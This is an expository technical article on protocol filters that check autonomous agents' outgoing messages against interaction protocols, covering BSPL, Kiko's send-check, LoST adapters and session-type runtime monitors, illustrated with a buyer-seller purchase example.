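# Protocol filters: checking an autonomous agent's messages against an interaction protocol before they are sent

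## Agents, protocols and message histories

A multiagent system consists of programs, called agents, that act for different people or organisations, called their principals, and interact by exchanging messages. A customer's agent and a shop's agent arranging a sale form a small multiagent system. The usual examples come from commerce, healthcare and finance, and language models have recently added more. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) point out in *Strabo* that an assistant that shops or books travel for its user will often have to deal with other users' agents, and that Google and others have begun to publish standards for these interactions. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for agents with separate principals, includes examples such as family members' agents planning a shared holiday and two legal teams' agents drafting a contract together.

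These principals have little reason to open their software to one another. A shop keeps its margins private, and a customer does not reveal the most it would pay. Different people also wrote the agents, often without knowing of each other, so no agent can rely on how its counterpart works internally. Industrial standards are designed for the same situation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that in A2A, a protocol Google published in 2025 for delegating work between agents, one agent cannot see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. The agents therefore share only their messages.

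*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) uses the term "reasoner" for the part of an agent that decides what to send. The reasoner holds the principal's private decision logic, which might consult a price list, a budget, or a stock database that triggers an order when an item runs out.

Independently built agents need written rules to do business with each other. An interaction protocol sets these rules by naming the roles (such as Buyer and Seller), the messages that pass between them, and the conditions under which the agent in each role may send each message. It leaves other decisions to the agents' principals. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) uses a protocol named Purchase to present a system for programming agents. An agent called Bob plays Buyer and an agent called Sally plays Seller. Bob asks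 for a quote on an item, Sally names a price, and Bob either buys or rejects. Sally's policy might be to offer lower prices to repeat customers, and Bob's might be to buy only what fits its budget, but the protocol includes neither policy. Singh (2012) notes in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* that an agent can never be required to send a message, so Bob may ask for a quote and then send nothing more without violating the protocol.

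### What an agent can know about an exchange

Agents of this kind communicate asynchronously. An agent hands its message to the communication infrastructure, such as the Internet or a message queue, and continues without waiting for the receiver. Chopra and colleagues assume only that the infrastructure does not invent or corrupt messages. It may deliver messages out of order or lose some of them. UDP, the minimal Internet transport protocol that Kiko agents use, behaves this way.

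An agent that has not received an expected message cannot tell whether it was ever sent. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, describe a seller that has shipped the goods but received no payment. The buyer may not have paid, or the payment message may be late or lost. A more reliable transport would not resolve this, because the buyer may never have sent the message. Their solution is for the seller's agent to send a reminder once a day, up to five times, much as a human supplier would.

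An agent can therefore rely only on its record of the messages it has sent and received. Each sending is called an emission and each arrival a reception, and the set of an agent's emissions and receptions is its history. Two agents in the same exchange often have different histories, because a message enters the sender's history when it is sent but enters the receiver's only when it arrives, if it arrives.

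Chopra and colleagues require that whether an agent may correctly send a message follow from its own history alone. They explicitly exclude the global state of the system, because it may include events that the agent has not observed. Suppose Sally's quote is still in transit. An observer with a view of both computers would see it, but Bob cannot, so he could not follow a rule that depended on it. They also explicitly exclude the future, because a decision cannot depend on what has not happened yet.

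Private beliefs are a less obvious case, since Bob can access its own beliefs, but no other agent can. If the correctness of a purchase depended on whether Bob sincerely believed it could pay, Sally could never tell a correct purchase from an incorrect one. Early agent languages such as KQML and FIPA's defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the parties. The toolsuite paper rejects these languages because independently built agents hide their internal representations from each other.

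In the 2020 architecture, receptions need no comparable test, because receiving a message is correct whenever sending it was. If a message would leave the receiver in a contradictory state, the sender should not have sent it. Otherwise, the network would have to apply every application's rules to block such messages.

Judging each agent by its own history makes the protocol's designer responsible for preventing conflicts between agents. In Abrupt Cancel, an example from Singh's 2012 paper, a buyer places an order, after which the buyer may cancel and the seller may send the goods. Either message settles the outcome of the deal. If the buyer cancels while the seller's message is in transit, both agents have acted correctly on what they knew, but the deal has two outcomes. The fault lies in the protocol, which lets two roles settle the same question at the same time. Singh's verifier finds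 such races by translating the protocol into logical constraints and testing whether they allow a conflicting run, so a designer can catch the races before anyone builds an agent.

### Reading a protocol in BSPL

Most protocol languages prescribe the order of messages. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which has no construct for order. A BSPL protocol states what the sender must know, and must not know, to send each message, and any ordering follows from these requirements. The items of information in a message are its parameters, and the value of a parameter is its binding. In BSPL, an agent knows a binding if some message in its history carries it.

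One line of the Purchase protocol reads:

`Seller -> Buyer: Quote[in ID key, in item, out price]`

The agent playing Seller sends the agent playing Buyer a Quote, which carries an ID, an item and a price. The word before each parameter is its adornment. *In* means that the sender must already know the parameter's binding from an earlier message. *Out* means that the sender must not yet know any binding, and sets one by sending the message. So Sally can send a Quote only after learning an ID and an item, and only if she knows of no price for that ID. Singh explains in the 2012 paper that an out binding has the force of a declaration, so the seller is fixing the price for this deal rather than reporting one.

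The remaining adornment, *nil*, also requires that the sender not know the binding, but sending the message leaves the parameter unset. The basic Purchase protocol does not use nil, but Christie and colleagues add it when they extend the protocol to let Seller withdraw a quote. They add a Rescind message that sets the parameter `rescinded`, and they mark `rescinded` as nil in the Buy message. Bob may then buy only while it does not know `rescinded`. Rescind can arrive before the Quote, in which case Bob's agent still records it and Bob cannot buy when the Quote arrives.

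The receiver of a message learns the bindings of all its *in* and *out* parameters, and nothing from its *nil* parameters. Bindings never change once set, so an agent's knowledge only grows. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) builds this into its formal rules for sending and receiving. Once an agent knows a parameter that a message has as *out*, it can therefore never send that message, at least within the same deal.

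That qualification is needed because Bob may be buying several things at once. The word *key* marks the parameter that distinguishes one run of the protocol, called an enactment, from another. If ID 1 goes with a bat, then a Quote for ID 1 and a ball is a contradiction, but a Quote for ID 2 and a ball belongs to another enactment. The idea comes from relational databases. In his original paper, Singh treats a protocol as a table whose rows are its enactments, and the key serves as the primary key. A key can also combine several parameters. In an insurance protocol from the same paper, it combines the policy number and the claim request, so one policy can give rise to any number of claims.

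The whole of Purchase, with RFQ standing for "request for quotes", comes to four messages:

| Message | Sender and receiver | Sender must know (*in*) | Sender must not know, and sets (*out*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQ | Buyer to Seller | nothing | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller to Buyer | ID, item | price |
| Buy | Buyer to Seller | ID, item, price | done |
| Reject | Buyer to Seller | ID, price | done |

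The protocol also declares ID, item, price and done as its own parameters, and an enactment is complete when all of them have bindings.

The table doesn't specify an order for the messages, but the information each one needs allows only one. RFQ is the only message that needs no prior knowledge, so every enactment begins with it. Quote needs an item, which Seller can learn only from an RFQ. Buy and Reject need a price, which only Quote produces. The parameter `done` carries no commercial information, but the protocol needs it to make Buy and Reject mutually exclusive. Both messages set `done`, so after sending one, Bob knows `done` and cannot send the other. The race that spoils Abrupt Cancel cannot occur here because the same role sends both messages.

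The price in Reject matters as well. If Reject required only the ID and the item, Bob could turn down an offer before Sally had made one. (A worked example later in the Kiko paper prints Reject with the item in place of the price, which looks like a slip.)

The protocol sets no upper limit on the price, so Sally could quote a million for a bat. Singh deliberately left such limits out of BSPL in 2011, arguing that they depend on how the agents work internally and belong in a separate account of what the messages mean, such as what a quote commits the seller to.

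### One purchase, step by step

In one enactment, Bob asks about a bat under ID 1 and Sally quotes a price of 5. The table shows what each agent's history contains after each event.

| Event | Bob's history (Buyer) | Sally's history (Seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty |
| Bob sends RFQ (ID 1, bat) | RFQ | empty |
| Sally receives RFQ | RFQ | RFQ |
| Sally sends Quote (ID 1, bat, 5) | RFQ | RFQ, Quote |
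| Bob receives Quote | RFQ, Quote | RFQ, Quote |
| Bob sends Buy (ID 1, bat, 5, done) | RFQ, Quote, Buy | RFQ, Quote |
| Sally receives Buy | RFQ, Quote, Buy | RFQ, Quote, Buy |

At the start, Bob can send an RFQ but Sally cannot send anything. Sending the RFQ fixes the item for ID 1, but Bob can still open other enactments. In the Kiko example, Bob also asks about a ball under ID 2. The two requests may reach Sally in either order, which makes no difference because what Sally may send under ID 1 depends only on what its history contains for ID 1.

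When Sally receives the RFQ for the bat, she knows the ID and the item but not the price, as Quote requires. Her reasoner sets the price, which the protocol does not constrain. The quote enters Sally's history as soon as she sends it, but it enters Bob's only when he receives it, so until then he can neither buy nor reject.

Once the Quote arrives, Bob can reply with either Buy or Reject. The sample reasoner in the Kiko paper buys anything priced under 20, so at a price of 5 it chooses Buy. It must also supply a value for `done`, which can be anything; the sample program uses "cool". Bob can then no longer send Reject under ID 1. Sally's history won't show that Bob accepted until the Buy message arrives, and it never will if the network loses the message. To be safe, Bob can send the same message again, which does no harm because the second copy repeats the bindings in the first.

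In this run Bob's reasoner chose only messages that the protocol allowed. A badly written reasoner might not. Christie and colleagues print a short program with this kind of bug, which tries to send both Buy and Reject in the same enactment. To stop such messages, Chopra and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, placed a component called the protocol filter between the reasoner and the communication infrastructure. The filter keeps the agent's history and checks each message the reasoner tries to send against the protocol and that history. If the message is correct, the filter sends it. Otherwise, it discards the message and reports an exception to the reasoner.

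## How the filter checks a requested message

The filter checks a message when the reasoner asks to send it. Suppose Sally's quote of 5 for the bat has arrived and Bob's reasoner decides to buy. It gives the filter a complete Buy message with ID 1, the bat, the price of 5 and some value for `done`. The filter looks up ID 1 in Bob's history, finds the RFQ and the Quote, and compares the request with the protocol's line for Buy. Bob must already know the ID, the item and the price, and must not yet know `done`. These conditions hold, so the filter adds the Buy to Bob's history and passes it to the network.

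When a message is incorrect, the filter that Chopra and colleagues describe discards it, reports an exception, and leaves the history unchanged. If the filter refused to send a Reject because its price was wrong but recorded it anyway, Bob would count as knowing `done`. The filter would then block a correct Buy because of a message that Sally never received. With the history unchanged, the failed request doesn't affect the exchange, and the reasoner can correct it and try again.

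The filter has to record a correct message in the history and send it, and the order matters if the program crashes between the two steps. The filter that Christie and colleagues describe records the message first. If the history survives the crash, the worst outcome is that Bob has a record of a Buy that Sally never receives, which looks to Sally's agent like any other lost message. If the filter sent the message first, Sally could receive a Buy that is missing from Bob's history, and after a restart the filter would let Bob reject the same quote.

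Chopra and colleagues use the term "emission correctness" for the rule that an agent's own history determines what it may send. Because of this rule, the filter can check a message without contacting any other system, such as Sally's agent or a central server, even while the network is down.

The filter handles arriving messages more simply. It adds them to the history and notifies the reasoner, which can ignore them. Kiko's filter also discards arrivals that contradict the history. In the toolsuite paper, Chopra and colleagues describe the Kiko filter as a loop. On each pass, it either receives a message, if one is available, or runs a piece of the reasoner that an event has triggered, then checks and sends the result. An arrival can therefore affect later checks, but it cannot change the history during one.

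### Why the filter sits inside the agent

An argument from the design of computer networks counts against having a single network component check every agent's messages, even though this would spare each principal the trouble of installing a filter. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that the network cannot completely provide a function that depends on knowledge only the applications at either end of a connection have. They called this the end-to-end argument. The network can provide a partial version of such a function, which may improve performance, but the applications still have to do the whole job themselves.

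The main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network, a faulty disk or a software bug at either end may lose or alter some of the data, so the program has to read the copy back from the receiving disk and compare its checksum with the original's. With that check in place, a more reliable network saves some retries but doesn't make the copy any more correct. Programmers at MIT learned that they needed such a check after using a network that verified each packet on every hop between gateways. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where the checksums gave no protection. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to find them by comparing the files with old listings.

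Whether a message complies with a protocol depends on the sending agent's history. A component between Bob and Sally could detect the Quote in transit, but not whether it reached Bob before he sent a Buy. To check Bob's messages properly, the component would need an up-to-date copy of his history, including his messages with other agents by other routes. To check every agent's messages, it would need all their histories and every protocol they use.

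Networks can offer the weaker guarantee that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. Chopra and colleagues (2020) explain why a protocol should not rely on this either. In one of their examples, a buyer accepts a seller's offer and then instructs a bank to pay the seller. The bank's transfer can reach the seller before the acceptance does, even if every connection preserves order, because the two messages travel on different connections. Saltzer and colleagues had noted the same limit for programs that send requests to several sites. Ordered delivery also makes messages wait for unrelated ones. Chopra and colleagues conclude that agents should check a protocol's constraints themselves and need no ordering guarantees from the network. BSPL suits this arrangement because its rules depend on what a sender knows, regardless of the order in which the sender learned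 it.

Some systems let a central component, called a synchronizer, decide which of several conflicting actions took place. In Abrupt Cancel, where the buyer cancels while the seller is shipping, the synchronizer could accept whichever message it saw first. In *Langshaw*, Singh and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary, because network delays rather than the buyer and seller would determine whether the sale went ahead. They prefer to specify in the protocol which party has priority over which piece of information.

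A drawback of putting the filter in the agent is that other agents have to rely on its principal to install it. In a comparable case, Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should encrypt their own data, but accept that a network may also encrypt all traffic to guard against a program that deliberately leaks information. The end-to-end argument shows where a complete check is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. For simplicity, the 2020 architecture assumes that agents without a filter send no incorrect messages.

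### From LoST to Kiko

Singh described the filter in *LoST* in 2011, before it had its current name, as a software layer between an agent's internal logic and the network. Each agent has its own copy of the layer, called an adapter. LoST stands for Local State Transfer, because each message transfers part of what one agent knows to another. Singh designed it for "myopic" agents, which act on what they currently know, do not look ahead, and may attempt moves that would make the exchange invalid. The adapter prevents those moves.

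A LoST adapter stores the agent's history as database tables, one for each type of message. When the agent requests a message, the adapter searches the tables for a match for each of the message's parameters. It throws an exception if it finds no match for an *in* parameter, or if it finds a match for an *out* or *nil* parameter, and each of these three cases has its own kind of exception. If the message passes, the adapter tries to insert it into the table for its type. The insertion fails if the message lacks a required value, duplicates a stored message, or contradicts a stored message with the same key. If the insertion succeeds, the adapter forwards the message to its recipient.

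When the adapter applies these steps to Purchase, the exception it throws can depend on a value with no meaning. Suppose Bob has sent a Buy with "cool" as the value of `done` and now requests a Reject with the value "rejected". The adapter searches for "rejected", does not find it, and so treats `done` as unknown. It catches the error only on insertion, when the Reject contradicts the stored Buy, and throws an exception for an inconsistent message. Had Bob used "cool" both times, the search would have succeeded and the adapter would have thrown the exception for a known *out* parameter. The adapter stops the Reject in either case, but a reasoner that relies on the exception to identify its mistake would get a different answer in each.

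LoST also explains how Bob can safely send a message twice, even though a second request for the same Buy would fail because Bob would by then know `done`. Singh distinguishes business messages from the technical messages that carry them. The adapter checks and records the business message once, and the layer below may transmit any number of copies. The receiving adapter drops the extra copies without notifying its agent, so the agent does not respond twice. The adapters have to keep every message. Singh points out that businesses already log their messages for operations, regulators and analysis, but the checks themselves add overhead.

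*Stellar*, Günay and Chopra's 2018 programming model for BSPL agents, describes the mistakes that make such checks necessary. An agent may make up a value it never received, alter one it did receive, or send two mutually exclusive messages. Günay and Chopra trace many of these errors to agents that run several enactments at once. For example, a buyer comparing offers from several sellers has to share prices between the parts of the program that deal with each seller, and a small bug can carry a price from one purchase into another.

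The adapter became the protocol filter in the 2020 architecture, which Chopra and colleagues used to compare several protocol languages. Kiko followed in 2023 with a working implementation for BSPL. In Kiko the filter is again called an adapter, and the reasoner consists of one or more functions called decision makers. Christie and colleagues divide the adapter's checking work among four parts:

| Part | What it does |
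|---|---|
| Receiver | Takes incoming messages from the network |
| Local Store | Holds the agent's history |
| Checker | Compares requested and incoming messages with the protocol and the history |
| Emitter | Puts approved messages on the network |

A requested message goes from the decision maker to the Checker. If the message is valid, it enters the Local Store and goes on to the Emitter. An incoming message goes from the Receiver through the Checker to the Local Store. Another part of the adapter, Enablement, uses the Local Store to determine which messages the agent could legally send next, and gives them to the decision makers as partly filled forms.

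Bob and Sally run the same adapter code, and two agents enacting an insurance protocol would run it too. A programmer adds the decision makers and a short configuration that lists the protocol, the agents in each role and their network addresses. The configuration also gives each multiagent system an identifier, which every message carries, so Bob can run Purchase with several sellers without mixing up their messages.

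Kiko is less explicit than its predecessors about what happens when a check fails. LoST names an exception for each kind of error, and the 2020 architecture returns an exception to the reasoner. Kiko's formal rules cover only successful checks. If a check fails, no rule applies, so the adapter sends nothing and the agent's state stays the same.

### The send-check

Christie and colleagues formally define the Checker's test for outgoing messages. In slightly simplified notation, let H be the agent's history, n the message it asks to send and m a message in H. The sets in(n), out(n) and nil(n) contain the parameters of n adorned *in*, *out* and *nil*, respectively, and n[p] is the value of parameter p in n. The set bound(m) contains the parameters to which m gives a value, namely its *in* and *out* parameters. The relation m ~ n means that the two messages share a context, which requires them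 to belong to the same multiagent system and agree on the key parameters they have in common. In Purchase, messages between Bob and Sally share a context when they have the same ID.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No earlier message in the context gives one of n's *in* parameters a different value | for all m ∈ H with m ~ n and all p ∈ bound(m) ∩ in(n): m[p] = n[p] |
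| Out-compatible | No earlier message in the context gives a value to a parameter that n sets | for all m ∈ H with m ~ n: bound(m) ∩ out(n) = ∅ |
| Nil-compatible | No earlier message in the context gives a value to a parameter that n requires to be unknown | for all m ∈ H with m ~ n: bound(m) ∩ nil(n) = ∅ |
| Derived | Each of n's *in* values appears in some earlier message in the context | for all p ∈ in(n) there is an m ∈ H with m ~ n, p ∈ bound(m) and m[p] = n[p] |
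| Enabled | The agent a is the sender of n, and n meets the four conditions above | sender(n) = a, and n is consistent, out-compatible, nil-compatible and derived with respect to H |

Kiko lets a decision maker request several messages at once, so the complete send-check applies to a set T. It has two requirements:

- The agent is enabled to send every message in T.
- For any two different messages m and n in T with m ~ n, bound(m) ∩ out(n) = ∅ and bound(m) ∩ nil(n) = ∅.

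The consistency and derivation checks both compare a message's *in* values with earlier messages. The consistency check rules out contradictions, but an agent could pass it by inventing a price that no earlier message mentions. The derivation check prevents this by requiring a source for each value. If the history never gives a parameter two values in one context, a message that passes the derivation check is also consistent.

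The formulas above differ from the printed ones in two places where the printed versions, read literally, would stop the protocol from working. The printed formula for "derived" requires that p be an *in* parameter of the earlier message. Sally could then never send a Quote, because she learns the item from the RFQ, where it is an *out* parameter. The definition's wording requires only that the values come from earlier messages in the same context, and Kiko's algorithm for computing forms accepts any value known in the context. The definitions given by Singh, in the 2012 semantics paper, and by Günay and Chopra also accept a value from any earlier message that contains it.

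The other problem is that the test on sets, as printed, requires T to be compatible with T, so it also compares each message with itself. A Buy shares a context with itself and gives `done` a value, so it would conflict with itself, as would every message with an *out* parameter. Since the Kiko paper's examples send single Buy messages successfully, the test must apply only to pairs of different messages. Both problems are slips in the notation and don't affect the design.

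All the constraints apply within an enactment, and each message contains the key that identifies its enactment. The adapter can therefore go straight to the relevant entries instead of searching every message the agent has sent or received.

### Five requests from Bob

In the following examples, Bob's history contains RFQ(1, bat) and Quote(1, bat, 5). For the Reject request, it also contains the Buy from the row above. The table omits nil-compatibility because the basic Purchase protocol has no *nil* parameters.

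| Request | Consistent | Out-compatible | Derived | Compatible within the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy(1, bat, 5, cool) | yes | yes | yes | yes | sent |
| Reject(1, 5, rejected), after that Buy | yes | **no** | yes | yes | discarded |
| Buy(1, ball, 5, cool) | **no** | yes | **no** | yes | discarded |
| Buy(2, ball, 5, cool) | yes | yes | **no** | yes | discarded |
| Buy(1, bat, 5, cool) and Reject(1, 5, rejected) together | yes | yes | yes | **no** | both discarded |

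The valid Buy takes its ID and item from the RFQ or the Quote and its price from the Quote. Neither message gives `done` a value, so Bob is free to set it.

Once the Buy is in the history, a Reject for the same ID breaks out-compatibility. Its ID and price are correct and have a source, but Reject also sets `done`, which the Buy has already set. The filter does not compare the two values, so a Reject with "cool" would fail in the same way. Kiko therefore avoids the odd behaviour of LoST's exceptions.

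The Buy for a ball under ID 1 has the wrong item, an error Günay and Chopra call value alteration. It is inconsistent because the RFQ and the Quote both give the item as a bat. It also fails derivation because no message under ID 1 mentions a ball.

Günay and Chopra call the Buy under ID 2 value fabrication. Bob's reasoner has taken the price of 5 from the purchase of the bat and used it to order a ball for which Sally has quoted no price. Bob's history contains no messages under ID 2, so the request contradicts nothing and passes the consistency and compatibility tests. It fails the derivation test because its ID, item and price have no source in that enactment. If Bob had already sent an RFQ for the ball under ID 2, only the price would lack a source.

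When Bob requests a Buy and a Reject together, each would pass a check against the history alone, because the other is not in the history yet. The filter detects the conflict only by comparing the two messages with each other, which shows that both set `done`.

Nil-compatibility can fail only in the extended protocol. For example, it fails when Bob requests a Buy under an ID for which he has already received a Rescind.

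### Sending several messages at once

When Bob requests a Buy and a Reject together, Kiko's adapter sends neither. Christie and colleagues argue that choosing one would be arbitrary and could lead to an outcome the agent did not intend. The adapter can detect that the two messages exclude each other, but it has no information about whether Bob's principal wants the bat. Failing both requests leaves the decision to the reasoner, which can try again with a consistent set.

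The Kiko paper calls a group of messages that an agent requests together an emission set. Emission sets are useful when one decision requires several messages. In one example, Bob has quotes for several possible gifts and works out the best combination to buy. The decision maker then requests a Buy for each gift in the combination and a Reject for each of the rest. These messages have different IDs, so they do not conflict. In another example, Sally wants to order a replacement from a supplier whenever she delivers an item. Her decision maker can put the delivery and the order in the same set, even though they go to different agents under different protocols. If the filter rejected the order, the delivery would not go out either.

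The guarantee covers sending, not delivery. The messages travel separately, and the network may lose one of them. Sally's delivery notice could arrive while the order to the supplier is lost, and Sally would then have to send the order again.

A message in a set also cannot depend on information from another message in the same set, because the filter compares every *in* parameter with the history as it was before the request. For example, Sally could not send a Quote and a Rescind for it together, because Rescind requires a price already in her history. She would have to send the Quote before requesting the Rescind.

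Programmers who do not need emission sets can write a decision maker that handles one form (a partly filled message) at a time and either completes it or returns nothing. A completed message then has no others in its set to conflict with, and Christie and colleagues note that the adapter is certain to send it.

### What Christie and colleagues prove about the check

Kiko's theorems are about a simple mathematical model of a multiagent system. Each agent has a history, a set of incoming messages and a set of outgoing messages, and the system changes in one of three ways. An agent can receive a message, which adds it to the agent's history. The network can copy a message from its sender's outgoing set to its receiver's incoming set, and a lost message is one that the network never copies. An agent can also make a decision. The adapter computes the enabled forms, and a decision maker completes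 some of them. If the completed forms pass the send-check as a set, the adapter adds them to the agent's history and outgoing set. The model treats the whole decision as a single step, so nothing else can change the agent's history during it.

The first theorem, on compliance, states that every state such a system can reach corresponds to a state that the protocol allows. A decision may add several messages at once, whereas the protocol's semantics adds them one at a time, so the proof has to match one step of the system with a series of steps in the protocol. The send-check makes this possible by ensuring that each message in an approved set is valid given the history, and that no message in the set gives a value to a parameter that another requires to be unknown. The agent could therefore have sent the messages one after another, in any order, with the same result.

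The theorem assumes that every agent in the system follows the model's rules and that the network delivers only messages that some agent sent. It guarantees compliance only with the protocol as written, so filters do not prevent the race in Abrupt Cancel, where each message is valid given its sender's history.

A verifier has to find such races in the protocol itself. In the toolsuite paper, Chopra and colleagues describe Tango, a newer verifier than Singh's. They gave it a faulty purchase protocol in which the buyer's payment and the seller's shipment both set a parameter named `paid`. Tango took about two milliseconds to find a sequence of messages that gave `paid` two values.

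The full send-check compares each requested message with the history, even though the adapter has just used the same history to compute the forms. Christie and colleagues prove that the adapter can skip this comparison and check only that the messages in the set are compatible with each other. The proof assumes that decision makers start from enabled forms and don't change the values already in them. It also assumes that decisions are atomic, because otherwise the history could change during a decision and invalidate a form that was valid at the start.

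The two checks are equivalent only if agents choose a new key for each new enactment, a condition the definitions do not state. An RFQ has no *in* parameters, so Bob always has a blank RFQ form available, with both the ID and the item left to fill in. Suppose Bob has already used ID 1 for the bat, and a decision maker completes the blank form with ID 1 and a hat. The full check rejects this RFQ because ID 1 already has an item. The other check lets it through because it compares the RFQ only with other messages in its set. Kiko's sample program chooses new keys by generating a random identifier for each RFQ.

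Atomic decisions also limit an agent to running one decision maker at a time. Christie and colleagues consider letting several run at once to use more processors. Two decision makers could then start from the same history, and one could choose to buy the bat while the other chose to reject it. Each would produce a set with no internal conflict, so the faster check would approve both. The adapter would have to return to the full check, and finish checking and recording one set before starting on the next. Christie and colleagues expect this to be slower, but they give no measurements for either version.

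**Completeness.** A filter that blocked every message would never let an agent break a protocol, so compliance alone doesn't show that a filter is useful. The remaining theorem is that for any run the protocol allows, there are decision makers that would produce it, as long as every message sent arrives. The delivery assumption is necessary because no decision maker could get Bob to a valid purchase if the network kept losing Sally's quotes. Under that assumption, the filter never rules out a run that the protocol permits, but a particular decision maker still may. For example, if Bob is programmed to buy everything, he will never produce a run that ends in Reject.

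## Filters for protocols that prescribe message order

Kiko's filter checks what Bob knows to determine whether he may send a Buy. Most protocol languages instead specify the order of messages. A filter for such a protocol needs only Bob's current position in the sequence, not his full history.

Many of these languages build on session types. A session is one run of a protocol, much like an enactment in BSPL. A session type describes the messages a participant sends and receives during a session, and their order. Usually a compiler checks a program against its session type before the program runs. Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, point out that this often isn't possible in distributed systems, because some of the source code may be inaccessible and the components may use different programming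 languages. A monitor can instead compare the program's messages with the type while the program runs.

### From a global protocol to a state machine

The designer starts with a global protocol, which lists the exchanges as an outside observer would see them. Scribble is a protocol language based on session types. Chopra and colleagues use it in their 2020 evaluation to write a purchase protocol with delivery and payment. Cut down to the four messages of the running example, it looks like this:

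```
global protocol Purchase(role Buyer, role Seller) {
  RFQ(ID:String, item:String) from Buyer to Seller;
  Quote(ID:String, item:String, price:Int) from Seller to Buyer;
  choice at Buyer {
    Buy(ID:String, item:String, price:Int) from Buyer to Seller;
  } or {
    Reject(ID:String, price:Int) from Buyer to Seller;
  }
}
```

The semicolons fix the order. The parameter `done` is no longer necessary, because the `choice` construct already makes Buy and Reject mutually exclusive.

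A tool then derives a local protocol for each role, a step called projection. It keeps only the exchanges in which the role takes part and preserves the structure of choices and loops. Purchase has only two roles, so each local protocol keeps every exchange, as either a send or a receive. The choice between Buy and Reject is an internal choice for Bob, who makes it freely, and an external choice for Sally, because Bob's message determines it.

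Finally, the tool compiles each local protocol into a finite state machine. The buyer's machine has four states:

| State | Permitted event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | send RFQ to Seller | 2 |
| 2 | receive Quote from Seller | 3 |
| 3 | send Buy to Seller | 4 |
| 3 | send Reject to Seller | 4 |
| 4 (end) | none | |

Suppose Bob has asked about the bat and received Sally's quote of 5, so his machine is in state 3. His reasoner requests a Buy. The filter finds a matching transition, sends the message and moves the machine to state 4. If the reasoner then requests a Reject, the filter refuses it, because state 4 has no transitions. It would also refuse a Buy requested in state 2, before the quote arrived.

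Kiko's filter would refuse the same two messages. If Sally quoted for a bat under ID 1, it would also refuse a Buy for a ball under that ID. The machine would accept this Buy because it checks only that a message has the right name and the right types of data. Chopra and colleagues show that a machine derived from Scribble would similarly accept a request for a fig followed by an offer of jam.

Some monitors close this gap with assertions, which are conditions on message contents. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues generate monitors that store earlier values so that later assertions can refer to them. In one example, an assertion checks that an access token matches the username sent at login. A designer could use this feature to require that the item in a Buy match the item in the RFQ. The designer would have to write such a condition for every repeated value, whereas in BSPL the *in* adornment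 and the key already imply it.

### Monitors built from session types

Neykova built monitors of this kind for Python programs (*Session Types Go Dynamic or How to Verify Your Python Conversations*, 2013). The use case came from a project that manages data from a large network of ocean sensors and has to regulate third-party applications on its system. The project had already integrated part of the monitoring tool.

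The design depends on complete mediation, meaning no message takes effect unless it passes through a monitor. Each monitor runs outside the program it checks, and the message queue routes all the program's incoming and outgoing messages through the monitor. A session begins with an invitation that contains a session identifier, a role and a reference to the local protocol. The monitor compiles that protocol into a machine and stores the machine in a table under the session identifier.

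Every later message includes the identifier, so the monitor can find the right machine directly. It then looks up the entry for the current state and the message's label, sender and receiver. The entry gives the next state and any assertion to check. In the ocean-sensor protocol, for example, an assertion requires data packets from an instrument to be smaller than 512 megabytes.

Keeping one machine per session also avoids a limitation that Chopra and colleagues found in several languages when they tried to specify a buyer and seller who run many price enquiries at once. In Scribble, the natural solution is a loop, but each round must finish before the next begins. With Neykova's monitor, each enquiry can be its own session. Chopra and colleagues object to relying on session identifiers because the protocol doesn't specify how to use them. Developers must ensure, for instance, that no two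 requests use the same identifier. A single identifier also cannot express one-to-many relationships, such as an insurance policy with many claims.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues built STMonitor, a tool that generates monitors for sessions between two parties. The monitor sits between a trusted party and an untrusted one, which may be written in any language. If it detects an invalid message, it records a violation and halts, whereas a protocol filter would discard the message and let the session continue. Some earlier session-type monitors, by Bocchi and colleagues, are closer to a filter because they drop invalid messages and forward the rest.

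Both Neykova and Bartolo Burlò and colleagues measured how much time their monitors add:

| Monitor | Test | Compared with | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neykova | Client and server, three series of tests | Forwarding without checks | around 20% |
| Neykova | Sessions of increasing length | Forwarding without checks | 12%, falling to 9% |
| STMonitor | Web requests (HTTP) | Direct connection | 4.81% |
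| STMonitor | Postfix, a widely used mail server | Direct connection | 6.68% |
| STMonitor | Simple request and reply over HTTP | Direct connection | 13.82% |
| STMonitor | Python's basic mail server | Direct connection | 33.98% |

The overhead of Neykova's monitor falls in longer sessions because it builds the machine only once. STMonitor's highest overhead figure comes from a mail server that does nothing with the mail it receives. This server responds very quickly, so any delay is large relative to its response time.

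The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Neykova's baseline already includes the time to route messages through a forwarding program, so the percentages measure only the checking. STMonitor's figures include routing time, but this was short because the monitor ran in the same process as the trusted party; running it as a separate process was slower. Without similar measurements for Kiko, it is unclear whether checking against a state machine is faster in practice than checking against the history.

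### What the monitors guarantee

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues call a monitor sound if it flags only programs that violate their session type, and complete if it can flag every program that does. They prove that the monitors they generate are sound. They also prove that a monitor with access only to a program's messages cannot be both sound and complete, unless the protocol has no messages.

Part of the proof concerns a program that should send a message but stops instead. The program violates its type, so a complete monitor would have to flag it. But that monitor would also flag a correct program that had not sent its message yet, because it receives nothing from either one. The rest of the proof uses a program that cannot handle one of the messages it should accept. Until that message arrives, the program looks the same as a correct one.

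The first of these cases does not arise in BSPL, because sending is always optional. A filter therefore has to check only the messages that an agent asks to send.

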